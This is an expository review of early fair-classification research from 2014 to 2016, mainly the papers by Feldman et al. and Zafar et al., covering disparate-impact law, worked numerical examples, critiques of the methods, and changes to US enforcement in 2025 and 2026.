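# Early papers on fair classification from the FAT/ML workshops and related venues, 2014 to 2016

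## The workshops, the law and the problem of fair classification

Fair classification is the part of machine learning that studies how to keep automated yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, from falling more harshly on one race, sex or other legally protected group. Lawyers and computer scientists call a characteristic such as race or sex a protected attribute, though some papers use "sensitive attribute". Researchers had worked on the problem since at least 2008, but it became a recognisable field between 2014 and 2016, around a series of workshops called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML).

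Three papers from those years set much of the field's vocabulary. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, altered the data before training. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, built a fairness condition into the training. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, adjusted the predictor after training. Of the three, only *Fairness Constraints* is confirmed as a FAT/ML workshop paper.

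### What a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of two answers. To build one, people collect cases for which they already know the answer. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), a set of course slides from the University of Waterloo, uses the example of pictures labelled by whether they contain a cat. A learning algorithm looks for a function that reproduces those labels and, ideally, also labels new pictures correctly. A lender can do the same with past borrowers. The description (the "features") might include income, years in the current job and postcode, and the label is whether the borrower repaid.

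That procedure doesn't refer to race or sex, but the algorithm will use any pattern that lowers its error, including one created by discrimination. If a bank's loan officers used to turn down women with good incomes, and the bank trains on the officers' decisions, the classifier that best fits the data will also turn down women with good incomes. Repayment records make better labels than the officers' decisions, but they cover only the people who got a loan.

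Deleting the protected attribute from the data usually fails to make a classifier fair. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who blogs as mathbabe, gives the standard example in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), her report on the first FAT/ML workshop. If a model that sorts résumés drops race but keeps zip code, the effect of race remains. Suppose a town has equal numbers of blue and green applicants, and that 90% of the green ones but only 5% of the blue ones live in the same four zip codes. Knowing only whether applicants live there, someone could guess their group correctly more than nine times in ten. A classifier that marks down applicants from those zip codes therefore has nearly the same effect as one that marks down green applicants.

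Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, because the remaining features also encode the protected attribute. Real data rarely have a proxy as clean as the four postcodes. More often, a dozen features each carry a little information about the group and the learner combines it, so a person deleting suspicious columns by hand cannot tell when to stop. A lender that never records the attribute also cannot check how its decisions affect each group.

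### Measuring the gap between groups

$A$ is the protected attribute, $Y$ is the true outcome (1 if the person would repay), and $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's decision (1 if it accepts). Here is an invented record of a lender's 200 applicants, assuming we know whether each would have repaid.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay, and accepted | 48 | 24 |
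| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Would default, and accepted | 8 | 14 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates whatever the true outcomes: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{blue}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{green})$. This lender fails it by a wide margin, accepting far fewer green applicants than blue. The true positive rate, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1)$, is the share of people with the good true outcome whom the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0)$, is the share of people with the bad true outcome whom it accepts. Both rates are the same for blue and green applicants, so the lender treats good risks alike and bad risks alike across the two groups, despite the gap in selection rates.

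The lender cannot easily have both. To accept 56 green applicants, it would have to take at least 26 who would default, even if it accepted all 30 who would repay. The false positive rate for green applicants would then be at least 37%. The conflict comes from the different repayment rates, 60 in 100 against 30 in 100, so a better algorithm would not remove it.

Which measure should take priority depends on what one believes about that difference. If the 30 is a product of past discrimination, or if the records measure repayment badly for green borrowers, then a lender that equalizes error rates perpetuates the injustice. Demographic parity has a different weakness, which is that a lender could satisfy it by choosing 56 green applicants at random.

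An engineer can intervene at three points, whatever the target. Pre-processing methods change the data, in-training methods change the learning procedure, and post-processing methods change the finished predictor's outputs. The choice often depends on which of these the engineer can change. Someone publishing a data set can repair it without knowing which learning algorithm others will use on it. With a scoring system bought from a vendor, an engineer can usually change only the outputs.

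### The American law behind the definitions

The early papers took their concept of discrimination largely from US employment law, which recognises two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. Disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral leads to a much worse outcome for one group, whether or not anyone intended it.

Disparate impact entered the law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, recounts the case. The opinion is hostile to the doctrine, but the facts are not in dispute. Duke Power required a high school education or a pass on a standardised intelligence test. Both requirements held back black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly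 related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reading Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as covering the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. An employer could defend a practice only by showing business necessity, meaning that the practice had a real connection to job performance.

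In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, joined three other federal bodies in adopting the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines contain the 80% rule, which computer scientists later took up. The disparate impact ratio is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group, and if it is below 0.8, the agencies will generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. The lender in the table has a ratio of 38/56, or 0.68, and would need to accept seven more green applicants to reach 0.8. The guidelines offer this threshold as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

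A low ratio also proves much less in law than the computer science papers can suggest. Under the procedure that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The ratio is relevant only to the plaintiff's first step and does not show whether the test measures something the job requires.

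*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) involved a conflict between the rules against disparate treatment and disparate impact. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had acted because of race and lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have been liable had it kept the results.

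An engineer who sees that a model rejects too many green applicants, and then changes the decisions for that group, is doing something uncomfortably close to what New Haven did. But the firefighters had already taken the exam and were counting on the results, and the Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. The ruling therefore leaves more room to change a model before anyone uses it than to override its decisions afterwards.

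### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has since turned against the doctrine. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (23 April 2025), made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed every agency to deprioritise enforcing such liability, including under the employment provisions of Title VII.

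The Department of Justice (2025) then removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money. The change took effect on 10 December 2025, and the Department of Transportation issued a matching rule. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In consumer credit, a rule in force from 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test", according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

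For the early papers, the change matters most in employment law. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional, because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent and so push employers to decide by race. In the Office's view, business necessity requires only that a practice be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. The Office also wrote that even race-neutral actions amount to intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. Read literally, that would cover all three methods for repairing classifiers, regardless of the stage at which they intervene.

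The EEOC has moved in the same direction. In July 2026 it proposed to stop collecting the reports in which employers break down their workforces by race and sex (EEOC, 2026). It also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, including the 80% rule. According to the National Law Review, final action is scheduled for November 2026, to take effect from January 2027, but no final rule had been issued when its article was written. The article adds that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

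None of this repeals Title VII. As the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out, private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, and so can plaintiffs under state law. Former EEOC leaders, whose reply Husch Blackwell summarises in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and that it overlooks the majority's own way of reconciling disparate treatment and disparate impact. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that traditional civil rights law is still one of the few tools for holding automated hiring systems to account. For now, mostly private litigants and the states will use that law.

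### Technical work before the workshops

Computer scientists had been working on fair classification for six years when the first workshop met. Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini (2008) searched records of past decisions for rules in which adding membership of a protected group to the conditions sharply raised the chance of a refusal. They also showed how rules that never mention the group can discriminate through a proxy such as a postcode. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders (2009) "massaged" the training data by changing the labels of some borderline cases. They gave favourable labels to some people from the disadvantaged group and unfavourable labels to an equal number from the favoured group, then trained the classifier as usual. Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues (2011) changed the training step by adding a penalty that grows with the statistical dependence between the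 classifier's predictions and the protected attribute.

Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2012) defined fairness in terms of individuals: a classifier should treat similar people similarly, given some measure of how alike two people are for the task. The definition is attractive but hard to use, because someone has to supply the measure. Richard Zemel and colleagues (2013) instead learned a new representation of each person that keeps what is useful for prediction while hiding group membership as far as possible.

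So both pre-processing and in-training methods existed before 2014. The field still lacked shared definitions and a place where the people working on these methods regularly met lawyers and policy researchers.

### From Montreal to a conference

At the start of 2014, President Obama called for a 90-day review of big data. The resulting White House report warned that data-driven decisions could have discriminatory effects even where nobody intended them, which is effectively disparate impact, and asked for more technical expertise to prevent this. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, by Hardt and his co-organiser Solon Barocas, presented their workshop as an answer to the report's request. The workshop was held in Montreal on 12 December 2014 as part of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The abstract on the NeurIPS site raises the questions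 of how to keep a classifier accurate while removing discriminatory bias, and which formal fairness properties are meaningful.

Feldman and colleagues had posted their paper the day before, and they almost certainly presented the work in Montreal too. O'Neil reported on mathbabe that Sorelle Friedler spoke about a project with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and all three co-wrote the paper. Friedler described a precise way to tell when the attributes that reveal race are gone, and a remedy that ranks people within their own group and keeps only the rank. O'Neil called this "essentially affirmative action", and did not mean it as an objection. Both ideas are in the paper. But O'Neil gives no title for the talk, and a talk is weaker evidence than a listing among a workshop's papers. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015) was formally published that August at KDD,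 the main data mining conference, held in Sydney, and appears on pages 259 to 268 of the proceedings.

The workshop's second meeting was in Lille in July 2015, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The ICML (2015) programme lists Zafar and colleagues' *Fairness Constraints* as a half-hour afternoon talk. Ruggieri and Kamishima spoke that morning, so the workshop by then included researchers from both the older data mining work and the new community. Friedler sat on the closing panel, which Venkatasubramanian moderated.

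Hardt, Price and Srebro's paper appeared in the main programme of NIPS in December 2016, two years after Hardt helped start the FAT/ML workshop at the same conference.

The field got its own conference in February 2018, in New York. Friedler co-edited the proceedings, *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (PMLR, 2018). The workshop also continued, holding its fifth meeting in Stockholm that July. It accepted four-page papers that their authors could still publish elsewhere. In the call for papers, the organisers (FAT/ML, 2018) asked for definitions of discrimination that would "move beyond distributional constraints such as demographic parity or the 80% rule".

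## Feldman et al.: testing data for disparate impact and repairing it

Feldman and colleagues started from the 80% rule, which the 2018 workshop organisers wanted the field to move beyond. Regulators apply the rule to decisions already made. Feldman's group wanted to check a data set before anyone trained on it, and to certify that no classifier using its features could break the rule, whatever outcome it predicted. If the data failed, they wanted to alter the features until it passed, while keeping as much useful information as possible.

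Feldman et al. explain the idea with two characters. Alice, an employer, runs an algorithm on her applicants' features and says she doesn't use the protected attribute. Bob has to check her for disparate impact, but the algorithm may be a trade secret, so he sees only the data. He tries to guess each applicant's group from the other features. If no method of guessing works much better than chance, Alice's algorithm can't treat the groups very differently. If it did, Bob could use its decisions to guess the groups.

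### From a gap in selection rates to a guess

The ordinary error rate is a poor score for Bob's guesses. If 95% of applicants are blue, he can be right 95% of the time by always answering "blue". Feldman and colleagues use the balanced error rate (BER), which averages the error rates on the two groups and counts each group equally:

$$\text{BER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{guess blue} \mid A=\text{green}) + P(\text{guess green} \mid A=\text{blue})\big]$$

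Always answering "blue" now scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A perfect guesser scores 0.

Suppose Alice accepts 30% of green applicants and 50% of blue ones, a disparate impact ratio of 0.6. Bob can guess that everyone she accepts is blue and everyone she rejects is green. He will be wrong about the 30% of green applicants she accepts and the 50% of blue applicants she rejects, so his BER, the average of these two error rates, is 0.40. This crude strategy beats chance only because the selection rates differ.

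The general case takes a little algebra. Let $\beta$ be the selection rate of the disadvantaged group, here green, and $s$ the selection rate of the blue group. Bob's strategy has a BER of $(\beta + 1 - s)/2$. The ratio $\beta/s$ is 0.8 or less exactly when $s \geq 1.25\beta$, and substituting that gives

$$\text{BER} \leq \frac{\beta + 1 - 1.25\beta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$$

With $\beta = 0.3$ the threshold is 0.4625, and Bob's 0.40 is well below it. Conversely, someone who can guess the group well enough can make decisions that have a disparate impact by accepting everyone they take to be blue. In this case $\beta$ is the share of green applicants whom the guesser mistakes for blue.

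To certify a data set, Bob trains a classifier to predict the group with as low a BER as possible, and he passes the data if the BER stays above the threshold. Feldman et al. use a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the decision boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and weight its mistakes so that both groups count equally. Certification requires the lowest BER that any classifier could reach, but a real algorithm may not get that low, so Bob could pass data with a weak classifier that he would fail with a stronger one. Feldman et al. stress that as algorithms get better at picking up subtle proxies for race or sex, they also become better tools for detecting those proxies.

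### Where the certificate fails

The threshold depends on $\beta$, which is a property of a particular classifier. The certificate is meant to cover every possible classifier, but the procedure uses a single $\beta$ estimated from the data.

Suppose that estimate is 0.3 and the lowest BER anyone can reach is 0.49. The data pass, because 0.49 is above 0.4625. An employer with very few jobs then trains a classifier on them that accepts 1% of green applicants and 2% of blue ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.5, far below 0.8, so the classifier has a disparate impact even though the data passed. Bob's strategy, applied to its decisions, has a BER of $(0.01 + 0.98)/2 = 0.495$, which is consistent with a minimum of 0.49.

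The BER depends on the difference between two selection rates, but the 80% rule depends on their ratio. If the minimum BER is 0.49, Bob knows that no classifier can open a gap of more than two percentage points. A gap of that size matters little to a group with a selection rate of 30%, but a great deal to one with a rate of 1%. A two-point gap satisfies the 80% rule only if the classifier accepts at least 8% of green applicants. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) states the theorem in a form that avoids this problem, with a threshold that depends on each classifier's own selection rate. It also shows that the largest possible gap equals the total variation distance between the groups, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

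Feldman and colleagues partly recognize this. They remark that the bound "becomes vacuous" as $\beta$ tends to 0, and that a company might exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and hiring few of them. Where $\beta$ is uncertain, they advise using the lowest plausible value. This addresses measurement error, but it doesn't stop a later user from picking a stricter cut-off. A certificate that held for every classifier would need a BER of exactly 0.5.

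One could also fault the 80% rule for using a ratio. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer breaks the rule although its rates differ by only half a percentage point, while the second satisfies it with a gap of 17 points. They doubt that the first is the more serious threat to equal opportunity. On that view, some of the cases the certificate misses matter less than the ratio suggests.

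In Feldman et al.'s tests, the certificate wrongly passed only a few versions of the data, all very close to the threshold, and they attributed these mistakes to errors in $\beta$. But their classifiers gave the favourable and unfavourable outcomes equal weight, which tends to keep selection rates well above zero. The tests therefore probably provide little evidence about very selective classifiers, where the certificate is weakest.

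### Repairing a feature

If the data fail, Alice can ask for a repaired copy. The repair leaves the protected attribute and the outcome labels alone, and changes the features one at a time. For each person it finds the rank of their value within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and substitutes the median of those values. With two groups, the median is simply the midpoint. If $F_a(x)$ is the share of group $a$ with a value of $x$ or less, the repaired value is

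$$\tilde{x} = \operatorname{median}_{g}\; F_g^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big)$$

where $g$ runs over the groups.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so they have the same rank within their groups and both get a repaired score of 625. (They call this the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations is about the 98th.) After the repair, both groups have an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. Bob can no longer learn anything about sex from the score, so his best possible BER is 0.5.

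The order within each group stays the same, so Alice can still pick the strongest women and the strongest men. Feldman et al. also prove that, of all the distributions the groups could share, the median one disturbs the data least, as measured by the total "earthmover distance" from the original distributions. If each group's scores are a pile of sand, the earthmover distance between two piles is the amount of sand one has to move to turn one pile into the other, times how far it travels.

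The repair does change the order between groups. A man and a woman who both scored 500 end up with 625 and 437.5. Alice needs to know an applicant's sex to calculate either number, and she needs it for every new applicant as well as for her training data. That looks a lot like disparate treatment. According to Raghavan and Kim, methods that use an individual's group have seen little use in hiring because developers worry about this risk. Feldman and colleagues point out that the repair could rank people within some other category instead. Texas does something similar when it admits the top tenth of every high school class to its state university, since the school a student attends correlates with race.

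Alice may also prefer a partial repair, which keeps more of the original signal. The geometric version moves each value a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its repaired value, so a half repair turns the man's 500 into 562.5 and the woman's 750 into 687.5. The combinatorial version moves a value part of the way through the ordered list of the groups' values at that rank. This can change the order within a group, and Feldman et al. only conjecture that more combinatorial repair increases fairness.

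The geometric version has a similar problem. Suppose one group's scores run evenly from 100 to 110 and the other's from 200 to 210. A 90% repair moves them to 145–155 and 155–165. The ranges are much closer but still don't overlap, so Bob can guess everyone's group perfectly. del Barrio and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue for a "random repair", which gives each person the fully repaired value with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves the original. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, no classifier can select the two groups at rates more than ten percentage points apart. However, two people from the same group with identical records may get different values by chance.

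### What the repair cost in accuracy

Feldman and colleagues tried the method on three data sets. The first contains the results of the 118 firefighters who took the New Haven promotion exam in *Ricci*. The second, the German credit data, classifies 1,000 borrowers as good or bad risks. Age was the protected attribute, and they split the borrowers at 25 because earlier work had found the most discrimination at that cutoff. The third, the Adult data, comes from a census and records whether each of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. They first deleted every feature without a natural order, because the repair needs ranks. They then used each data set in its unrepaired form and in 20 repaired versions, ten of each kind.

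Feldman et al. measured usefulness as 1 minus the BER for predicting the outcome, not the group, so 50% is chance. The ratio was below 0.8 in all three data sets before the repair and above 0.8 afterward. On the Adult data, a full repair lowered usefulness only from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, it lowered usefulness from about 72% to 50%, so the fully repaired features were no better than chance for telling good borrowers from bad.

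Feldman et al. suspect that something inherent in the German credit decisions explains the difference, but they don't investigate further. Sample size may also matter, because the procedure can't use more ranks than the smallest group has members. It therefore works more coarsely on the German data's 1,000 people than on the Adult data's nearly 50,000. Either way, a lender can't assume that its loss will be as small as the one found on the Adult data.

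A loss of accuracy isn't always bad either, since a classifier that reproduces discriminatory labels less closely may be a better one. The experiments can't separate that kind of loss from the loss of real information about who will repay. The *Ricci* data had no labels at all, so Feldman et al. treated the original pass mark of 70% as the truth, although the dispute was about the exam itself.

Repairing the Adult data for both race and sex reduced accuracy about as much as repairing them for whichever attribute alone caused the larger loss. Feldman et al. compared their results with published figures for three earlier methods, including that of Zemel and colleagues, and achieved higher accuracy at any given level of fairness. Part of that advantage came from their choice of classifier, since even without repair their logistic regression was fairer and more accurate than the baseline logistic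 regression in the earlier work.

### Features that reveal the group together

The proof that a full repair hides a person's group applies only to a single feature. When the data has several features, the method repairs each one separately, which isn't enough to hide the group.

Suppose applicants have two test scores, each spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. For blue applicants the two scores are always equal, and for green applicants the second is always 100 minus the first. Because each score has the same distribution in both groups, the repair changes nothing. But a lender that adds the scores and accepts anyone with a total of at least 120 will accept 40% of blue applicants and no green applicants, whose total is always 100.

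Bob would catch this if he ran his test again after the repair, because he uses all the features at once. Such cases are also rare in real data. Johndrow and Lum (2017), who raise the objection in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, grant that the method works well on the data sets in the original paper. They propose repairing the features in a chain, adjusting the first feature for the group, the second for the group and the adjusted first feature, and so on, so that no combination of the adjusted features reveals the group. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, repairing two features separately narrowed the difference between the groups' predictions but left one group with many more very high predictions. The chained repair made the two groups' distributions almost identical.

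Their method also handles yes-or-no features, which the original repair can't usefully change because it gives all the yeses in a group one value and all the noes another. Johndrow and Lum break such ties at random. They applied the chained repair to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be rearrested within two years. Predictions still differed greatly by race when race was left out of the model. After the repair they were nearly the same for every race, and accuracy fell only slightly. The method requires a good statistical model of each feature given the group and the features before it, and any error in these models lets some information about race back in.

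del Barrio and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML the next year as Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues (2019), repair all the features at once. They treat each person as a point in space, with one dimension per feature, and use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as cheaply as possible, to match the points of one group with those of the other. Matched points then move to a weighted average of the two. For a single feature and two equally weighted groups, this is the same as the original repair.

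Feldman et al. compared the approaches on the Adult data, using a logistic regression that had a ratio of about 0.50 and an error rate of 20.6% before repair.

| Repair | Ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature separately | 0.94 | 21.3% |
| All features jointly, one new point per person | 0.94 | 21.8% |
| All features jointly, several weighted points per person | 1.00 | 20.8% |

The last row has the best result, but it is weak evidence for joint repair itself, because the joint method with one new point per person did no better than separate repairs. The improvement came from splitting each person into several weighted versions, which is awkward for a lender who must give each applicant a single answer. The 95% confidence interval for separate repairs, 0.84 to 1.04, also includes perfect parity. Examples like the two test scores therefore support joint repair better than these results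 do.

Researchers are still working on the idea. A matching between two samples covers only the people in them, so *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends it with a smooth map. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares several methods for computing the shared distribution, some of which use neural networks. Most of the methods made a logistic regression fairer. The neural methods tended to keep accuracy but leave some of the gap between groups, while those that work directly on the sample points tended to close the gap but lose accuracy.

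### A ratio with the name of a doctrine

Other critics object to the use of the law. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists turned a screening device for regulators into a definition and gave it the name of a whole body of law. In a later version, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the rule to 1972 California guidance. According to one account of the drafting, 80% was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%.

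Courts mostly rely on tests of statistical significance instead. Raghavan and Kim give the example of two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one from 100 applicants of each sex and the other from 10. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disfavouring men. Watkins and colleagues add that Feldman and colleagues' definition differs from the rule. The federal guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while their definition compares it with the majority, which may be a different group.

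Feldman et al. had already conceded some of this. They note that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that business necessity can excuse a disparate impact, and that their definition ignores statistical significance. Yet they write in a caption to their results that only points with a ratio of at least 0.8 "are legal", which is the mistake their critics object to. The theorem doesn't depend on the law, though. For any other required ratio $\tau$, the threshold becomes $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - 1\right)$.

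The repair is harder to defend. Watkins and colleagues trace it to the misconception that removing bias just means changing the data until the ratio passes. The repair also has no equivalent of the business necessity defence, so it equalises a welding test for welders as thoroughly as an irrelevant school diploma. Raghavan and Kim also worry about the incentives, because a firm can tune its model to pass the expected statistical test without asking why the groups' results differed, and so make it very hard for a plaintiff even to start a case.

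## Zafar et al.: adding a fairness constraint to training

Feldman et al.'s repair requires knowing each new applicant's group. Zafar and colleagues wanted a classifier that selects the groups at similar rates without using the protected attribute in its decisions, so that it avoids both disparate impact and disparate treatment. They changed the training rather than the data. In *Fairness Constraints* (2017), a later version of the workshop paper, Zafar, Valera and colleagues add that methods which change the data don't account for the learning algorithm used afterwards, so they can reduce accuracy by an unpredictable amount.

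### Distances in place of decisions

Logistic regression, the simplest of their classifiers, gives each person a score $\theta^\top x_i$, where $x_i$ lists the person's features and $\theta$ lists the weights on them. It accepts everyone who scores 0 or more. The decision boundary is where the score is 0, so the score works as a signed distance from the boundary, positive on the accepted side and negative on the other. Training looks for the weights that minimize the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels.

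The obvious next step, requiring the weights to satisfy the 80% rule as well, makes the problem non-convex. A selection rate depends only on which side of the boundary people are. If the algorithm changes the weights slightly and nobody crosses, the rate stays the same and doesn't show which direction would help. When somebody does cross, the rate jumps. An algorithm can get stuck at a mediocre solution to a non-convex problem, whereas in a convex problem any local optimum is the best solution overall, and standard software finds it quickly.

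Zafar et al. therefore limit the covariance between the protected attribute and the signed distance. Let $a_i$ be 1 for a green person and 0 for a blue one, with average $\bar a$ over the $N$ people in the training data. The constrained logistic regression is

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad -c \,\le\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-\bar a)\,\theta^\top x_i \,\le\, c$$

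where $P(y_i=1 \mid x_i,\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta^\top x_i})$ and the engineer chooses $c$. The loss is convex. The covariance is a weighted sum of the scores, so it is linear in $\theta$, and the two limits just confine the weights to the space between two parallel planes. The problem therefore stays convex. The same constraint works for support vector machines, including those with curved boundaries.

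With two groups the covariance has a simple meaning. If a share $p$ of the people are green, each green person's score gets the weight $1-p$ and each blue person's gets $-p$, so the sum becomes

$$(1-p)\,p\,\bar d_{\text{green}} - p\,(1-p)\,\bar d_{\text{blue}} = p(1-p)\big(\bar d_{\text{green}}-\bar d_{\text{blue}}\big)$$

The constraint limits the difference between the groups' average distances, but the same $c$ allows a much larger difference when one group is small. Women make up 32.5% of the Adult data, so a $c$ of 0.1 lets the average distances of women and men differ by up to 0.46. For the 0.8% of people whose race is recorded as "Other", it allows a difference of about 13. Zafar et al. largely avoid this problem by setting $c$ for each attribute as a fraction of the unconstrained classifier's covariance.

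The protected attribute appears only in the constraint, so a lender has to know it for the past borrowers in the training data but can score a new applicant without it.

### What the constraint cost in accuracy

In the workshop paper, Zafar et al. tested the constraint on the 45,222 people in the Adult data with complete records. In this sample, 31.25% of men and 11.36% of women were in the high-income class, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.36 in the labels. Zafar et al. trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier with hinge loss and a support vector machine, and tightened $c$ from its unconstrained value to 0. They compared the results with two simpler approaches, relabeling people at random and relabeling them by an ad hoc rule, and published the results only as curves.

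The 2017 version gives figures for two synthetic data sets of 4,000 people, on which random guessing would be right half the time. The protected attribute is more closely related to the label in the second.

| | No constraint | Looser constraint | Tighter constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data set: accuracy | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| First data set: ratio | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Second data set: accuracy | 87% | 71% | 60% |
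| Second data set: ratio | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

Near-parity lowered accuracy by 13 points in the first case and by 27 in the second, where the classifier ended up only ten points better than a coin toss. Accuracy fell less on the real data. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, the journal version, report that an unconstrained logistic regression on the Adult data was 84.6% accurate and put 8% of women and 26% of men in the high-income class. As they tightened $c$, the two rates converged with what they call a small loss of accuracy, though they again show its size only as a curve.

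### Zero covariance with unequal selection rates

Suppose four green applicants have distances of −1, −1, −1 and +3, and four blue applicants have distances of +1, +1, +1 and −3. Both groups average 0, so the covariance is 0 and the classifier meets the strictest possible constraint. It accepts 25% of green applicants and 75% of blue ones.

Zafar and colleagues give a similar example in the journal version, in which one woman far on the accepted side of the boundary cancels out five women barely on the rejected side. They suggest removing such outliers before training, but that wouldn't help in the example above, where a quarter of each group is far from the boundary.

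Equal selection rates don't guarantee a covariance near zero either, although Zafar et al. write that they do in a large enough sample. Suppose half the members of each group have a distance of −1, and the other half have a distance of +1 in the blue group and +5 in the green group. Both selection rates are 50%, but the average distance is 0 for the blue group and 2 for the green group, so a strict constraint would rule out a classifier with perfect demographic parity.

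*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) calls a limit on average distances "fairly weak" and adds a constraint on how widely each group's distances spread. The added constraint catches some cases but not the first example, where the two sets of distances are mirror images and so have the same spread.

If $c$ is above 0, the algorithm can also get closer to meeting the constraint by shrinking the weights. Halving every weight halves the covariance without changing any decisions. The loss discourages this, because smaller weights make the predicted probabilities less confident, but doesn't prevent it. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) gives an example in which a version of the method that turns the constraint into a penalty has its best solution close to all weights being 0, where the classifier would make the same prediction for everyone.

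Zafar et al. describe their trade-off as "optimal", which is true in the sense that the problem is convex, so no other weights give a lower loss at the same covariance. But this guarantee does not extend to accuracy and selection rates, which are what a lender cares about. On the Adult data, a lower covariance did go with a higher ratio, but Zafar et al. acknowledge that they only observed this pattern and could not derive it. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) collects counterexamples from several other papers, including one in which a single extreme case greatly moved the decision boundary.

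### The later versions of the paper

The 2017 version appeared at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, with a new subtitle and a second method. Data on 41,188 bank clients motivated this method. The classifier predicts who will take out a term deposit, and clients aged 25 to 60 took one out much less often than younger and older clients. The constrained classifiers reached parity entirely by rejecting younger and older clients whom the original classifier had accepted, and a bank may not want to lose those customers.

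The new method reverses the problem. It makes the covariance as small as possible while keeping the loss close to $L(\theta^*)$, the loss of the unconstrained classifier:

$$\min_\theta \; \Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-\bar a)\,\theta^\top x_i\Big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta)\le(1+\gamma)\,L(\theta^*)$$

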